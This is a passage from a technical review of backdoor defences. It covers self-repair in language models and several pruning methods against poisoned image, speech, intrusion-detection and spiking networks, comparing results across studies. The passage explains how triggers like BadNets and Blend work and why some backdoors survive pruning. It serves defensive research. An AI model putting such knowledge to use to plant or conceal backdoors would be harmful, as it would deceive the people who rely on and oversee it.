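Both mechanisms therefore operate at once in the same model. Ahmad and colleagues could still describe much of the backup response with negative slopes, because they define a counterweight by its slope, not by whether the component helps or hinders. But the claim that self-repair is only the release of existing opposition seems too strong for this task.

Gupta and colleagues also found that larger models compensated less. They compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, after deletions that removed 0.5 points of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 points, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12. The small model had about 1.1 points of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the large one, and its other heads also responded more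 strongly.

A similar trend appeared in a second family of models. The trend contrasts with the finding that wider networks have more spare units, but a network with spare capacity doesn't necessarily use it when something else fails. These results all come from one simple task, so they don't show that large models compensate less in general.

### Behaviours without a backup

Compensation isn't universal. Rushing and Nanda remark, based on only anecdotal evidence, that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for heads that attend to the previous token or for heads that continue a repeated sequence.

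Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked directly for a backup. They studied how four models choose between people and things when completing a sentence. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" for one like "storm". They ranked the connections between components by a gradient-based score and measured performance by faithfulness, the share of the intact model's preference that remains, averaged over pairs of such sentences.

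Ablating the top 20 connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models. Ablating other groups of 20 connections did no comparable damage. Punzo and colleagues then removed these core connections and searched the rest of the network again. They also searched after removing the whole set of connections that was enough to produce the behaviour. Neither search found a strong backup circuit.

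Preserving 85% of the behaviour, however, took 1.74% of the connections in the Qwen model and between 7% and 13% in the others, more than earlier researchers had needed for the indirect-object task. A behaviour can therefore involve many connections and still depend on a few near the top of the ranking.

A possible reason for the lack of a backup is that one of the highest-ranked connections carries the words of the sentence into the first layer of neurons, and the verb is the only word that differs between the paired sentences. Later components can't easily compensate for information they never receive. The name-movers, by contrast, act near the end of GPT-2 small, when "Mary" is still available to any later head that attends to it. A backdoor might be similar, with few substitutes for the neurons that detect the trigger and more for the neurons that later push the output towards the attacker's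 label, but none of these studies tested a backdoor.

### Using a ranking from the intact model

McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by the effect of ablating them doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works. The three name-movers supplied 2.52 points of the margin, but deleting them lowered the margin by only about a ninth of that amount. Such a ranking can still be useful. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stay near the top even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance. Repair is also usually incomplete, so ablation still has some measurable effect.

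The ranking is less reliable for deciding what to delete next. A score that measures only the size of an effect, such as the ablation oracle, can rank a counterweight highly even though deleting it would strengthen the behaviour. The trigger-activated change has the same weakness, because the trigger may change the activation of neurons that oppose the backdoor as well as those that support it. Measuring after a deletion doesn't always solve this. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to "Mary" rose after the main three were deleted, L10.h7 repeatedly appeared in the top eight along with real backups.

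Pruning by rank can miss backup heads because they rank too low before the main heads are deleted. In Gong and colleagues' data, if someone deletes the three main name-movers and continues down the original ablation ranking, the next twenty heads include none of the eight backups. Ranking the heads by ablation again after the first deletion puts three backups in the top twenty, and ranking them by how much their effect has grown puts six there.

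## Pruning defences that work on image classifiers

Deleting a few per cent of an image classifier's neurons is often enough to remove an ordinary backdoor, and in the most favourable tests less than 1% will do. The right neurons are hard to find, because a defender without the trigger can't measure how much each one contributes to the backdoor. Each defence therefore ranks neurons by something the defender can measure, such as their activity on clean images or the size of their weights. If a defence has to delete most of a layer before the attack fails, the reason may be a poor ranking, and the backdoor may still depend on very few neurons.

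### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning relies on the idea that backdoor neurons stay inactive until the trigger appears. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation and deletes neurons, starting with the least active. When clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit, the defender stops pruning and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because deletions in later layers affect a network's behaviour more.

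They tested the defence on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces, and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits, and labelled each digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. The third read traffic signs, and mislabelled those with a Post-it note on them. Any wrong label for these signs counted as a success for the attacker, which makes the defender's job harder. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges in the second column where figures in the paper differ slightly.

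| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 98–99% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

When Liu and colleagues tested pruning alone, they stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate stayed high until they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, then fell sharply. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point.

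A backdoor can survive the loss of two-thirds of a layer more because of the order in which the defender deletes neurons than because the backdoor is extremely redundant. Liu and colleagues describe three rough phases. The defender first deletes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. Next, the defender deletes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack fails. After that, the defender starts to delete neurons that the ordinary task needs.

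Suppose a hypothetical layer has 100 neurons, of which 70 are idle, 5 carry the backdoor and 25 do the ordinary task. Fine-pruning would delete the 70 idle neurons before the 5 that carry the backdoor, while someone who had the trigger could delete those 5 first. The long plateau in the real networks therefore mostly reflects how many idle neurons the layer had. The sharp fall suggests that the neurons the backdoor needed were close together in the ranking, but it doesn't show how many there were.

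The pruning step also makes up for a weakness of fine-tuning. Clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons, so training on those images changes their weights very little. This fits the traffic-sign network, where fine-tuning alone hardly weakened the attack, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning alone eliminated the attack on the face network.

Pruning the quietest neurons also depends on the attacker leaving the backdoor in them. Liu and colleagues themselves built an attack that puts the backdoor in the same neurons as the ordinary task, so pruning alone fails to remove it.

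### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang rank neurons by how easily a small change to them disrupts the network. They multiply each neuron's weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ, with a separate δ and ξ for every neuron. They then search for the values that most increase the loss L on clean images:

max L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

The limit ε keeps the changes small. At the same ε, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one, and most of their mistakes were to choose the attacker's label, even though none of the images contained the trigger. Wu and Wang suggest that scaling up an inactive backdoor neuron's weights and bias can activate it on clean images, which partly sets off the backdoor.

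Another possible explanation was that the network favoured the target label because poisoning adds extra examples of that label to the training data. To check this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on data with the same imbalance, and it was about as hard to disrupt as an ordinary clean network.

To decide what to delete, they give each neuron a mask m, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They choose the masks to minimise

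α L(mw, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the second favours masks that leave the network hard to disrupt. With α = 0.2, the second term gets most of the weight. All masks start at 1. Each round changes δ and ξ once to increase the loss, then changes the masks once to reduce it. After 2,000 rounds, Wu and Wang delete every neuron whose mask is below 0.2, without fine-tuning afterwards.

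A ResNet-18 needs only 4,810 masks, so a little data is enough to learn them. With 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set, the method reduced the success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on average. Even with 50 images, no attack succeeded more than 5.7% of the time on average, but clean accuracy fell from about 94% to between 86% and 90%.

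In the main test network, the attack failed once slightly more than 5% of the neurons were pruned. Wu and Wang also learned masks without the perturbation term, and pruning about 5% of neurons by the resulting ranking still removed the backdoor. But clean accuracy then began to fall significantly, because the ranking mixed backdoor neurons with neurons needed for the task. The perturbations mainly helped to separate the two groups.

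The number of neurons the method deletes is a poor predictor of how much of the backdoor it removes. The following results are for the Blend attack, whose trigger is a faint noise pattern mixed into the whole image. "Steps" is the number of changes made to δ and ξ in each round.

| Limit ε | Steps | Neurons deleted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.4% |
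| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% |

Deleting 233 neurons, or 4.8% of the network, almost eliminated the attack, while deleting a different set of 296 left it working nearly a third of the time. Wu and Wang say this happened because a stronger search for disruptive changes makes too many neurons look suspicious, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. A defender who had the two lists of deleted neurons but not the trigger might reasonably have chosen the longer list.

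### Trigger-activated change and channel Lipschitzness

A researcher who has the trigger can measure directly which neurons respond to it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced the trigger-activated change for this purpose. For one channel, it is

TAC = average over images x of ‖F(x) − F(x with trigger)‖

F(x) is the channel's activation map, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across the map. A channel that the trigger suppresses can therefore score as high as one it activates. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers scored far higher than the rest.

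Defenders can't compute this score, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute based on the weights alone. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. If a channel has constant K, then

‖F(x) − F(x with trigger)‖ ≤ K × ‖trigger‖

where ‖trigger‖ is the size of the change the trigger makes to the image. A small trigger can only produce a large response in a channel with a large K. The reverse doesn't follow, because a channel with a large K might be sensitive to something other than the trigger.

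The exact constant is hard to compute, but it can't exceed the product of two things, the most that the channel's own weights can stretch their input and the most that each earlier layer can stretch its own. All the channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the stretch of their own weights, σ. Zheng and colleagues approximate σ from the filter and delete every channel for which

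σ > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ within the layer. They set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The whole procedure uses no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

This rule limits the share of a layer's channels that the defence can remove, because at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can be more than u standard deviations above their mean (Cantelli's inequality). The limit is 10% when u = 3 and less than 4% when u = 5.

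The defence reduced average attack success across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, average attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. The defence deletes channels that compression by weight size would keep. Accuracy stays high only if these outlier channels contribute more to the backdoor than to the ordinary task, which seems to have been true of these networks.

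The evidence that σ tracks the trigger-activated change is less complete. Zheng and colleagues show a strong relationship in a scatter plot for one BadNets network, and infer that it holds elsewhere from the success of the pruning. The best value of u also varied by architecture. Values of 3 to 4 generally did well, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work for other architectures.

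When u was close to 0, the defence deleted nearly all the channels, and for some attacks the measured attack success rate rose to 100% even though the backdoor hadn't recovered. A badly damaged network may give every image the same label, and if that label is the attacker's target, every triggered image counts as a success.

### Unlearning, and records left by poisoned training

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), Li, Lyu and colleagues find backdoor neurons by first training the network to get 500 clean images wrong until its accuracy is no better than guessing. This damages the features it uses for ordinary images but leaves the backdoor largely intact. They then try to restore accuracy on the same images by adjusting only one mask per filter, with a maximum of 1. The masks stay near 1 for filters that help with clean images and tend to fall towards 0 for filters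 that mostly serve the backdoor. Finally, they remove the low-mask filters from the original network.

The two stages must work at different levels of detail. If the second stage could adjust every weight, it could undo the first, and the masks would be uninformative. When Li and colleagues used the same level of detail in both stages, the backdoor features hardly changed. Without the unlearning stage, the defence also failed to reduce attack success. With both stages, it lowered the average success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%.

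A related approach looks for traces that poisoned training data leave in the network. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, define a backdoor neuron by what happens when someone deletes it:

sensitivity = backdoor loss of the network − backdoor loss without the neuron

The backdoor loss is the network's error on triggered images, measured against their true labels. It is high while the backdoor works, so a neuron has high sensitivity if deleting it helps restore the correct answers. This sensitivity measure is the ablation oracle applied to the backdoor. Like any test that deletes one neuron at a time, it would miss two neurons that can each fully compensate for the loss of the other.

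In backdoor neurons, the values before the non-linear function form two separate groups, one for clean images and one for triggered ones. In other neurons, the two groups overlap almost completely. A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for backdoor neurons by measuring each neuron's entropy, a measure of how spread out its values are. Once every neuron's values are scaled to the same variance, a single bell curve has the highest possible entropy, and values that form two separate groups have less.

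A defender with only clean images can use batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each channel. During training, it records the mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ of each channel's values, including those from poisoned images. The defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and computes how far the two records differ:

D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / 2σ̃² − ½

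Suppose a tenth of the training images carry the trigger, and the trigger raises a channel's average from 0 to 5, while the standard deviation is 1 both among images with the trigger and among those without it. The recorded mean is then 0.5 and the recorded standard deviation about 1.8, which makes D about 0.28. For a channel that the trigger doesn't affect, D is 0.

On CIFAR-10, the defence deletes channels whose D is more than three standard deviations above their layer's average, so it too can remove at most a tenth of a layer. Both versions reduced the success rate of all seven attacks to below 9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The batch-normalisation version worked with only ten clean images against three of the attacks. It presumably wouldn't detect a backdoor written directly into the weights after training, because the recorded values would not reflect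 any triggered images.

### Twelve attacks and four pruning methods

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 existing attacks against 17 defences. Four of the defences prune neurons, five fine-tune the network, and the rest try to detect backdoored networks, triggered inputs or poisoned training data. Many of the attacks use triggers that people can't see, or make the network's internal activations for triggered images similar to those for clean ones.

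The backdoor neurons still stood out when the trigger was hidden in these ways. Xu and colleagues computed the trigger-activated change of 512 neurons in each network and found some with much higher values in the backdoored networks than in clean ones. The comparison with clean networks matters because any visible change to an image will alter some activations, even in a network without a backdoor.

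These are the results of the four pruning defences on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The averages in the last column come from the paper's figures for the 12 attacks.

| Defence | Attacks reduced to below 10% success | Average success remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 4 of 12 | 56% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 8 of 12 | 16% |
| Channel Lipschitzness pruning | 9 of 12 | 23% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 6 of 12 | 23% |

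For 11 of the 12 attacks, at least one of the four methods reduced the attack's success rate to below 7%, though in one case clean accuracy fell by 14 points. The exception, Narcissus, still succeeded at least 49% of the time. Pruning the right set of neurons could therefore remove most of these backdoors, but a real defender wouldn't know which of the four pruned networks was safe.

One of the fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM, was more consistent. It shrinks unusually large weights through further training, and it reduced the success rate of all 12 attacks to 24% or less. Adjusting suspicious neurons may be safer than deleting them when the ranking is uncertain, because the network can keep whatever those neurons contribute to the ordinary task.

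### Agreement with trigger-activated change

One way to check a pruning defence is to see whether the neurons it ranks highest also have the highest trigger-activated change. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that the two rankings often agree poorly for fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning, channel Lipschitzness pruning and reconstructive neuron pruning. They argue that this is why these defences fail to remove some backdoors.

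Their own method estimates the trigger-activated change in the layer just before the output. For each label, they compute the smallest single shift in that layer's activations that would make the network give every clean image that label. A backdoor makes its target label unusually easy to reach, so the label with an exceptionally small shift is probably the target. On CIFAR-10, the method identified the right label for all six attacks they tried. The shift for that label also closely matched the real trigger-activated change and identified backdoor neurons more accurately than the older rankings. Using the shift to guide fine-tuning worked better than using it to choose neurons to prune.

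Iwahana and colleagues also ran the older defences and got much worse results than the original papers suggest. Several groups have tested defences on the same setup, a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

| Tested by | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Channel Lipschitzness pruning | Reconstructive neuron pruning |
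|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 5.3% | 0.5% | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4% | – |
| Li and colleagues | 15.1% | 0.5% | – | 0.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 100% | 2.7% | 33.1% | 6.9% |

Adversarial neuron pruning works in every row. The other three methods did worse in the two later studies than in the earlier ones. The groups poisoned different shares of the training data and gave the defences different numbers of clean images, so the networks weren't identical. Even so, the results vary too much to rely on a single paper's figure. Adversarial neuron pruning's results also varied against Blend, with the attack succeeding between 0.3% and 5% of the time in the first four studies and 91% in the fifth.

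Poor agreement with the trigger-activated change could well explain some of these failures, but a defence can succeed without close agreement. A neuron can respond strongly to the trigger without helping the backdoor, as the pair of copies with opposing output weights showed. The signal also has to pass through many layers, so two defences could both stop the attack by deleting entirely different neurons in different layers. A better test of a ranking is to delete neurons from the top and compare how quickly attack success and clean accuracy fall.

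### When a few neurons are enough

Pruning works most clearly against backdoors built from very few neurons. DFBA, one of the attacks Xu and colleagues tested, writes a backdoor directly into the weights, using a single neuron in each layer except the output. Before pruning, it succeeded on every triggered image. Three of the four pruning defences reduced its success rate to less than 10% with almost no change in clean accuracy, and fine-pruning reduced it to 0.03% but lowered clean accuracy by two points. Pruning the backdoor neuron in any one layer should be enough to stop such an attack.

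Backdoors learned from poisoned data can be nearly as concentrated. Li and colleagues counted the neurons their defence deleted from a ResNet-18. The percentages below use Wu and Wang's total of 4,810 neurons.

| Attack | How it works | Neurons deleted | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Mixes a faint pattern into the image | 28 (0.6%) | 0.3% |
| BadNets | Adds a small patch | 41 (0.9%) | 0.2% |
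| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 92 (1.9%) | 11.0% |
| LIRA | Learns a nearly invisible trigger | 112 (2.3%) | 13.5% |
| FC | Makes backdoor features resemble clean ones | 155 (3.2%) | 1.8% |

The defence deletes as many neurons as it can before clean accuracy falls too far, so some of these deletions were probably unnecessary. The counts for the first two attacks are therefore best read as upper limits on how many neurons must be deleted. Comparing them with the 233 neurons that Wu and Wang deleted to remove a Blend backdoor from the same kind of network also shows how much the ranking matters. More complex attacks generally needed more deletions. Li and colleagues conclude that such attacks create more backdoor neurons, but more deletions would also be needed if the ranking worked less well on these attacks.

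The number of neurons that must be pruned also depends on the layer. Wu and Wang planted a BadNets backdoor in a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits. Deleting 2 of its 48 convolutional channels reduced attack success from almost 100% to 0.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. When they pruned only the later, fully connected layer, deleting 150 of its 512 neurons still left attack success at 4.4% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. They suggest that a simple trigger depends mainly on neurons in early layers, which detect the pattern itself. In a network with no convolutional layers, trained on the same poisoned digits, they had to delete 560 of 2,000 neurons to reduce attack success to 1.9%.

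Removing a backdoor triggered by the same square in the corner of an image can therefore take two deletions or hundreds, depending on the network and where the defender prunes. A few deletions are enough if the backdoor passes through a small group of neurons in some layer, the ordinary task barely uses them, and the ranking puts them near the top. Standard poisoning often meets the first two conditions, probably because ordinary training does nothing to spread the response to a simple trigger over many neurons. An attacker who expects pruning can train the network to spread that response more widely.

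## Backdoors that outlast pruning

Pruning sometimes fails even against backdoors that nobody designed to resist it. In most of these failures, attack success stays high until the network has lost so many neurons that it no longer performs its ordinary task well. This can happen even if the backdoor has no spare neurons.

### Three explanations for the same curve

Suppose a defender deletes the least active neurons from a layer of 100 and has to stop after 70 because accuracy is falling, but the backdoor still works on every triggered input. The backdoor may be redundant, with 60 neurons carrying it and any 15 of them enough to make it work. It may instead overlap with the ordinary task. In that case, perhaps only 5 neurons carry it, but they are among the 30 most active because the network also uses them to recognise ordinary images. The ranking could also be at fault. The 5 neurons may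 contribute nothing to ordinary accuracy but still be active on ordinary images, so the defender never reaches them.

After 70 deletions, the attack succeeds 100% of the time in all three networks. A researcher who has the trigger could tell the networks apart by deleting the 5 strongest backdoor neurons directly, but most published failures don't include such a test, so researchers' explanations for those failures are mostly inferences.

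### Neurons that serve both tasks

Bachl and colleagues, in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained networks with five fully connected layers of 512 neurons to separate attacks from normal network traffic. Their backdoor made attack traffic pass as normal, and it worked on at least 99.8% of triggered inputs in two datasets. They tried deleting the least active neurons from all the layers, only the last layer, or only the first. None of these methods removed the backdoor, and heavy pruning lowered ordinary accuracy.

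They then checked several possible reasons for the failure, but pruning still did not work. They ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, and they tested whether dropout during training was to blame. They also reversed the backdoor so that it made normal traffic look like an attack, in case the small number of attack examples mattered.

Finally, Bachl and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's activation correlated with the trigger's presence. The neurons pruned first did not have the highest correlations, which is fairly direct evidence that the ranking was poor. Most neurons had correlations between 0 and 1, and the researchers conclude from this that most neurons served both tasks. That conclusion is less certain because the triggered inputs were themselves attack traffic. A neuron that detects attacks in general might therefore correlate with the trigger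 without helping the backdoor.

Fine-tuning didn't fix the defence. On its own, it took more computation than training a new network. When the researchers combined it with many pruning strategies, only pruning the first layer visibly weakened the backdoor, and mainly in one of the two datasets. They suggest that the first layer mattered because the trigger was so simple. Wu and Wang also found that pruning early layers worked best against a simple trigger.

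The same study had more success with random forests, which combine the decisions of many trees. Each tree sends an input to one leaf, which gives that tree's decision. The researchers removed the leaves that clean traffic used least. On one dataset, this reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero, and ordinary accuracy was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. Pruning probably worked better on random forests because triggered and clean inputs can end at different leaves, whereas a neuron usually responds to many kinds of input. On the other dataset, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time. The researchers attribute this to normal traffic that shared the trigger's unusual property, so pruning couldn't cleanly separate the two.

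Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, also blame shared neurons. They studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, and tested two architectures on three datasets. In each network, they measured the firing rate of every neuron in the last spiking layer before the output on 2,000 clean inputs. They then deleted the least active neurons first, about 1% of the layer at a time, until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The table gives the fall in attack success in percentage points, averaged over three training runs, with the standard error.

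| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits) | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | 25 ± 14 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | 12 ± 11 | 28 ± 27 |

The largest average fall in attack success was 28 ± 27 points over three runs, which is about what one would get if it fell by some 80 points in one run and hardly changed in the other two. Riaño and colleagues reasonably decline to count this as a consistent benefit. But if the runs did split this way, pruning removed most of the backdoor from one network and failed on two others trained in the same way.

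Riaño and colleagues argue that the attacker never touches the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. This can't be the whole explanation, because it is equally true of BadNets, which pruning often removes. The backdoor neurons might also have fired often on clean inputs without contributing much to the right answer, in which case pruning failed because of how the neurons were ranked. The test didn't include fine-tuning, which Riaño and colleagues expect would only have restored clean accuracy. But in Liu and colleagues' speech network, adding fine-tuning to pruning reduced attack success from 13% to 2%.

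We have more reason to expect overlap when the wrong label depends on the input's true class. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) points out that the network must then recognise the true class before it can choose the wrong label, so triggered inputs need much of the same processing as clean ones. The evidence is mixed. Veldanda and Garg (*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, 2020) tested a backdoor that relabelled each handwritten digit as the next one up, and fine-pruning reduced its success only from 96% to 57%. Liu and colleagues' speech backdoor changed spoken digits in the same way, yet fine-pruning almost eliminated it. A network may use shared neurons to recognise the digit but separate ones to change the answer, in which case pruning would only have to remove the separate ones.

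### The same trigger in different networks

Fine-pruning can succeed or fail against the same trigger depending on how the network was trained. Liu and colleagues had used it to eliminate a backdoor in a face-recognition network that responded to a pair of sunglasses. Veldanda and Garg trained the same kind of backdoor with different settings, such as the learning rate, and fine-pruning barely affected it. They also trained two networks with three triggers each: lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses. These are the attack success rates before and after fine-pruning:

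| Network | Lipstick | Eyebrows | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses only | – | – | 100% → 96% |
| Three triggers, one target person | 92% → 45% | 92% → 65% | 100% → 95% |
| Three triggers, three target people | 92% → 52% | 91% → 82% | 100% → 0% |

In the last network, the same pruning and fine-tuning that eliminated the sunglasses backdoor left the eyebrow backdoor mostly intact. A defender who found one trigger and confirmed that pruning had disabled it could easily miss the others.

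Veldanda and Garg explain fine-pruning's failure on the sunglasses-only network by showing that clean faces also activated its backdoor neurons, which fine-pruning assumes doesn't happen. This doesn't show that the network needed those neurons to recognise clean faces, so the cause could be overlap between the neurons used for the two functions or just a poor ranking. Redundancy seems less likely to be the main cause, since the activations already explain why the defender would have deleted the wrong neurons.

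### Removal at the cost of ordinary performance

In some networks, pruning weakens the backdoor but also damages performance on the ordinary task. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) tested fine-pruning on a model that generates molecules by refining random noise step by step. When activated, the backdoor makes the model produce chemically impossible molecules. The researchers pruned the model, then fine-tuned it for five passes through clean data.

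The first three columns of the table come from their test. The fourth is the share of normally generated molecules that are invalid, and the last is the difference between that share and the attack success rate.

| Neurons deleted | Attack success | Valid molecules, no trigger | Invalid molecules, no trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 97% | 3% | 97 points |
| 10% | 95% | 97% | 3% | 92 points |
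| 20% | 67% | 97% | 3% | 64 points |
| 30% | 54% | 86% | 14% | 40 points |
| 40% | 47% | 55% | 45% | 2 points |

Deleting 20% of the neurons removed about a third of the backdoor's effect without making ordinary molecules worse. Fine-tuning probably did not cause this drop, since 100 passes of fine-tuning alone left attack success at 99%. Deleting more neurons weakened the attack further but also ruined many ordinary molecules.

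Wang and colleagues treat the 47% attack success rate that remained after the heaviest pruning as evidence that the backdoor persisted. However, they count the attack as successful whenever a triggered molecule is invalid, and after that much pruning 45% of the model's ordinary molecules were invalid too. The comparison isn't perfect, because triggered and ordinary generation start from different kinds of noise, but most of the 47% could be due to general damage, and the backdoor might have almost disappeared. The defence still failed, because it left the model close to useless.

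The gradual decline is consistent with a behaviour spread over many neurons. A ranking that scattered the backdoor neurons among ordinary ones would produce a similar slope. So would overlap between the neurons serving the attack and those serving the ordinary task, and performance on both did fall together between 20% and 40% pruning. But losing 40% of a network's neurons might do that much harm to ordinary output whether or not any of them served the backdoor.

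Attack success is similarly hard to interpret in object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects in an image. Some backdoors make an object disappear from the detector's output. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) counts such an attack as successful whenever the detector fails to find the object. Pruning that damages the detector can therefore raise measured attack success even if it also destroys the backdoor.

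One study compared pruning, fine-tuning, the two combined, and FT-SAM as treatments for backdoored object detectors. Across backdoors that make a detector miss or mislabel an object, the best of the four still left a median attack success rate of 94.5% on general photographs and 65.3% on traffic signs. The study's own method, which fine-tunes the detector on images altered to imitate the effect of a trigger, reduced these figures to 16.3% and 3.7%, while the detector kept at least about 90% of its ordinary performance. The detectors could therefore lose most of the backdoor and keep working. But fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout a network, so this doesn't show that deleting a small set of neurons would have had the same effect.

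### When no single neuron is responsible

Some defences assume that one neuron, or a very small group, controls the backdoor. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a detector built on this idea, raises the activation of one neuron at a time, holds the rest of the layer fixed and checks whether the output swings towards one label. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger from each of the ten most suspicious neurons. If a reconstructed trigger works on more than 88% of clean inputs, ABS flags the network as backdoored.

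In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested ABS on two architectures and two image datasets, using a small patch as the trigger. When 11% of the training images carried the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, but ABS missed it, scoring these networks about the same as clean ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a few neurons dominate the backdoor only when the attacker poisons far more of the data, such as half of it. At lower rates, the behaviour may be scattered across many neurons. They conclude that the assumption behind ABS rarely holds in practice.

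The ABS results come from a test of detection, and a backdoor that no single neuron controls may still be easy to prune. Li and colleagues removed a BadNets backdoor from a ResNet-18 by deleting 41 neurons, which is too many for a method that stimulates neurons one at a time but less than 1% of the network. The ABS results therefore give good reason to doubt that a backdoor usually sits in one neuron, but they are much weaker evidence that it is too widely spread to remove.

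Veldanda and Garg make a related objection to ABS. A backdoor can require several neurons to be active at once, for example if it responds only when two different shapes appear together. ABS missed a backdoor of this kind. Such a backdoor should be easier to prune, because removing any one of the required neurons should disable it. Yet fine-pruning reduced its success rate only from 99.9% to 99.6%. Many neurons may have detected each shape, which would make the backdoor redundant. But fine-pruning also failed on most of Veldanda and Garg's other backdoors, so it may have deleted the wrong neurons here too.

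### A backdoor that needs very few weights

A backdoor can also survive pruning because it needs only a small part of the network. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pruned individual weights with the lottery-ticket procedure, removing the smallest fifth of the remaining weights in each round. One per cent of the training images carried a trigger, and they had no separate clean data.

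The networks kept both their ordinary accuracy and the backdoor until pruning had removed about 90% of their weights. With more than 99% removed, one network trained on CIFAR-10 still had an attack success rate of 94.5%, although its ordinary accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

Those two figures alone don't prove that the network still responded to the trigger, since giving nearly every image the attacker's label would produce much the same scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by searching for the smallest pattern that would push images towards the attacker's label. If a network always output that label, almost no pattern would be needed. The search on the sparse network found a pattern that worked 99.6% of the time, while a similar search on the full network found one that worked only 48.0% of the time. This suggests that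 the few remaining weights preserved information about the trigger, so the researchers propose using such networks to detect backdoors.

The order of deletion is a simpler explanation for this result than redundancy, which isn't needed because less than 1% of the weights were enough for the backdoor. The procedure always removed the smallest weights, so the backdoor could survive if it depended on large ones. Channel Lipschitzness pruning does nearly the opposite by deleting the filters whose weights can stretch their input most.

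The training schedule also helped the backdoor survive, because triggered images were in the training data at every round and the network could relearn the backdoor after each set of deletions. Even so, attack success in the sparsest networks fell after just ten more training steps on the poisoned data. The practical risk is at more ordinary levels of pruning. Someone compressing a downloaded network could delete most of its weights, smallest first, find that accuracy is unchanged and still have a working backdoor.

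### Results across many networks

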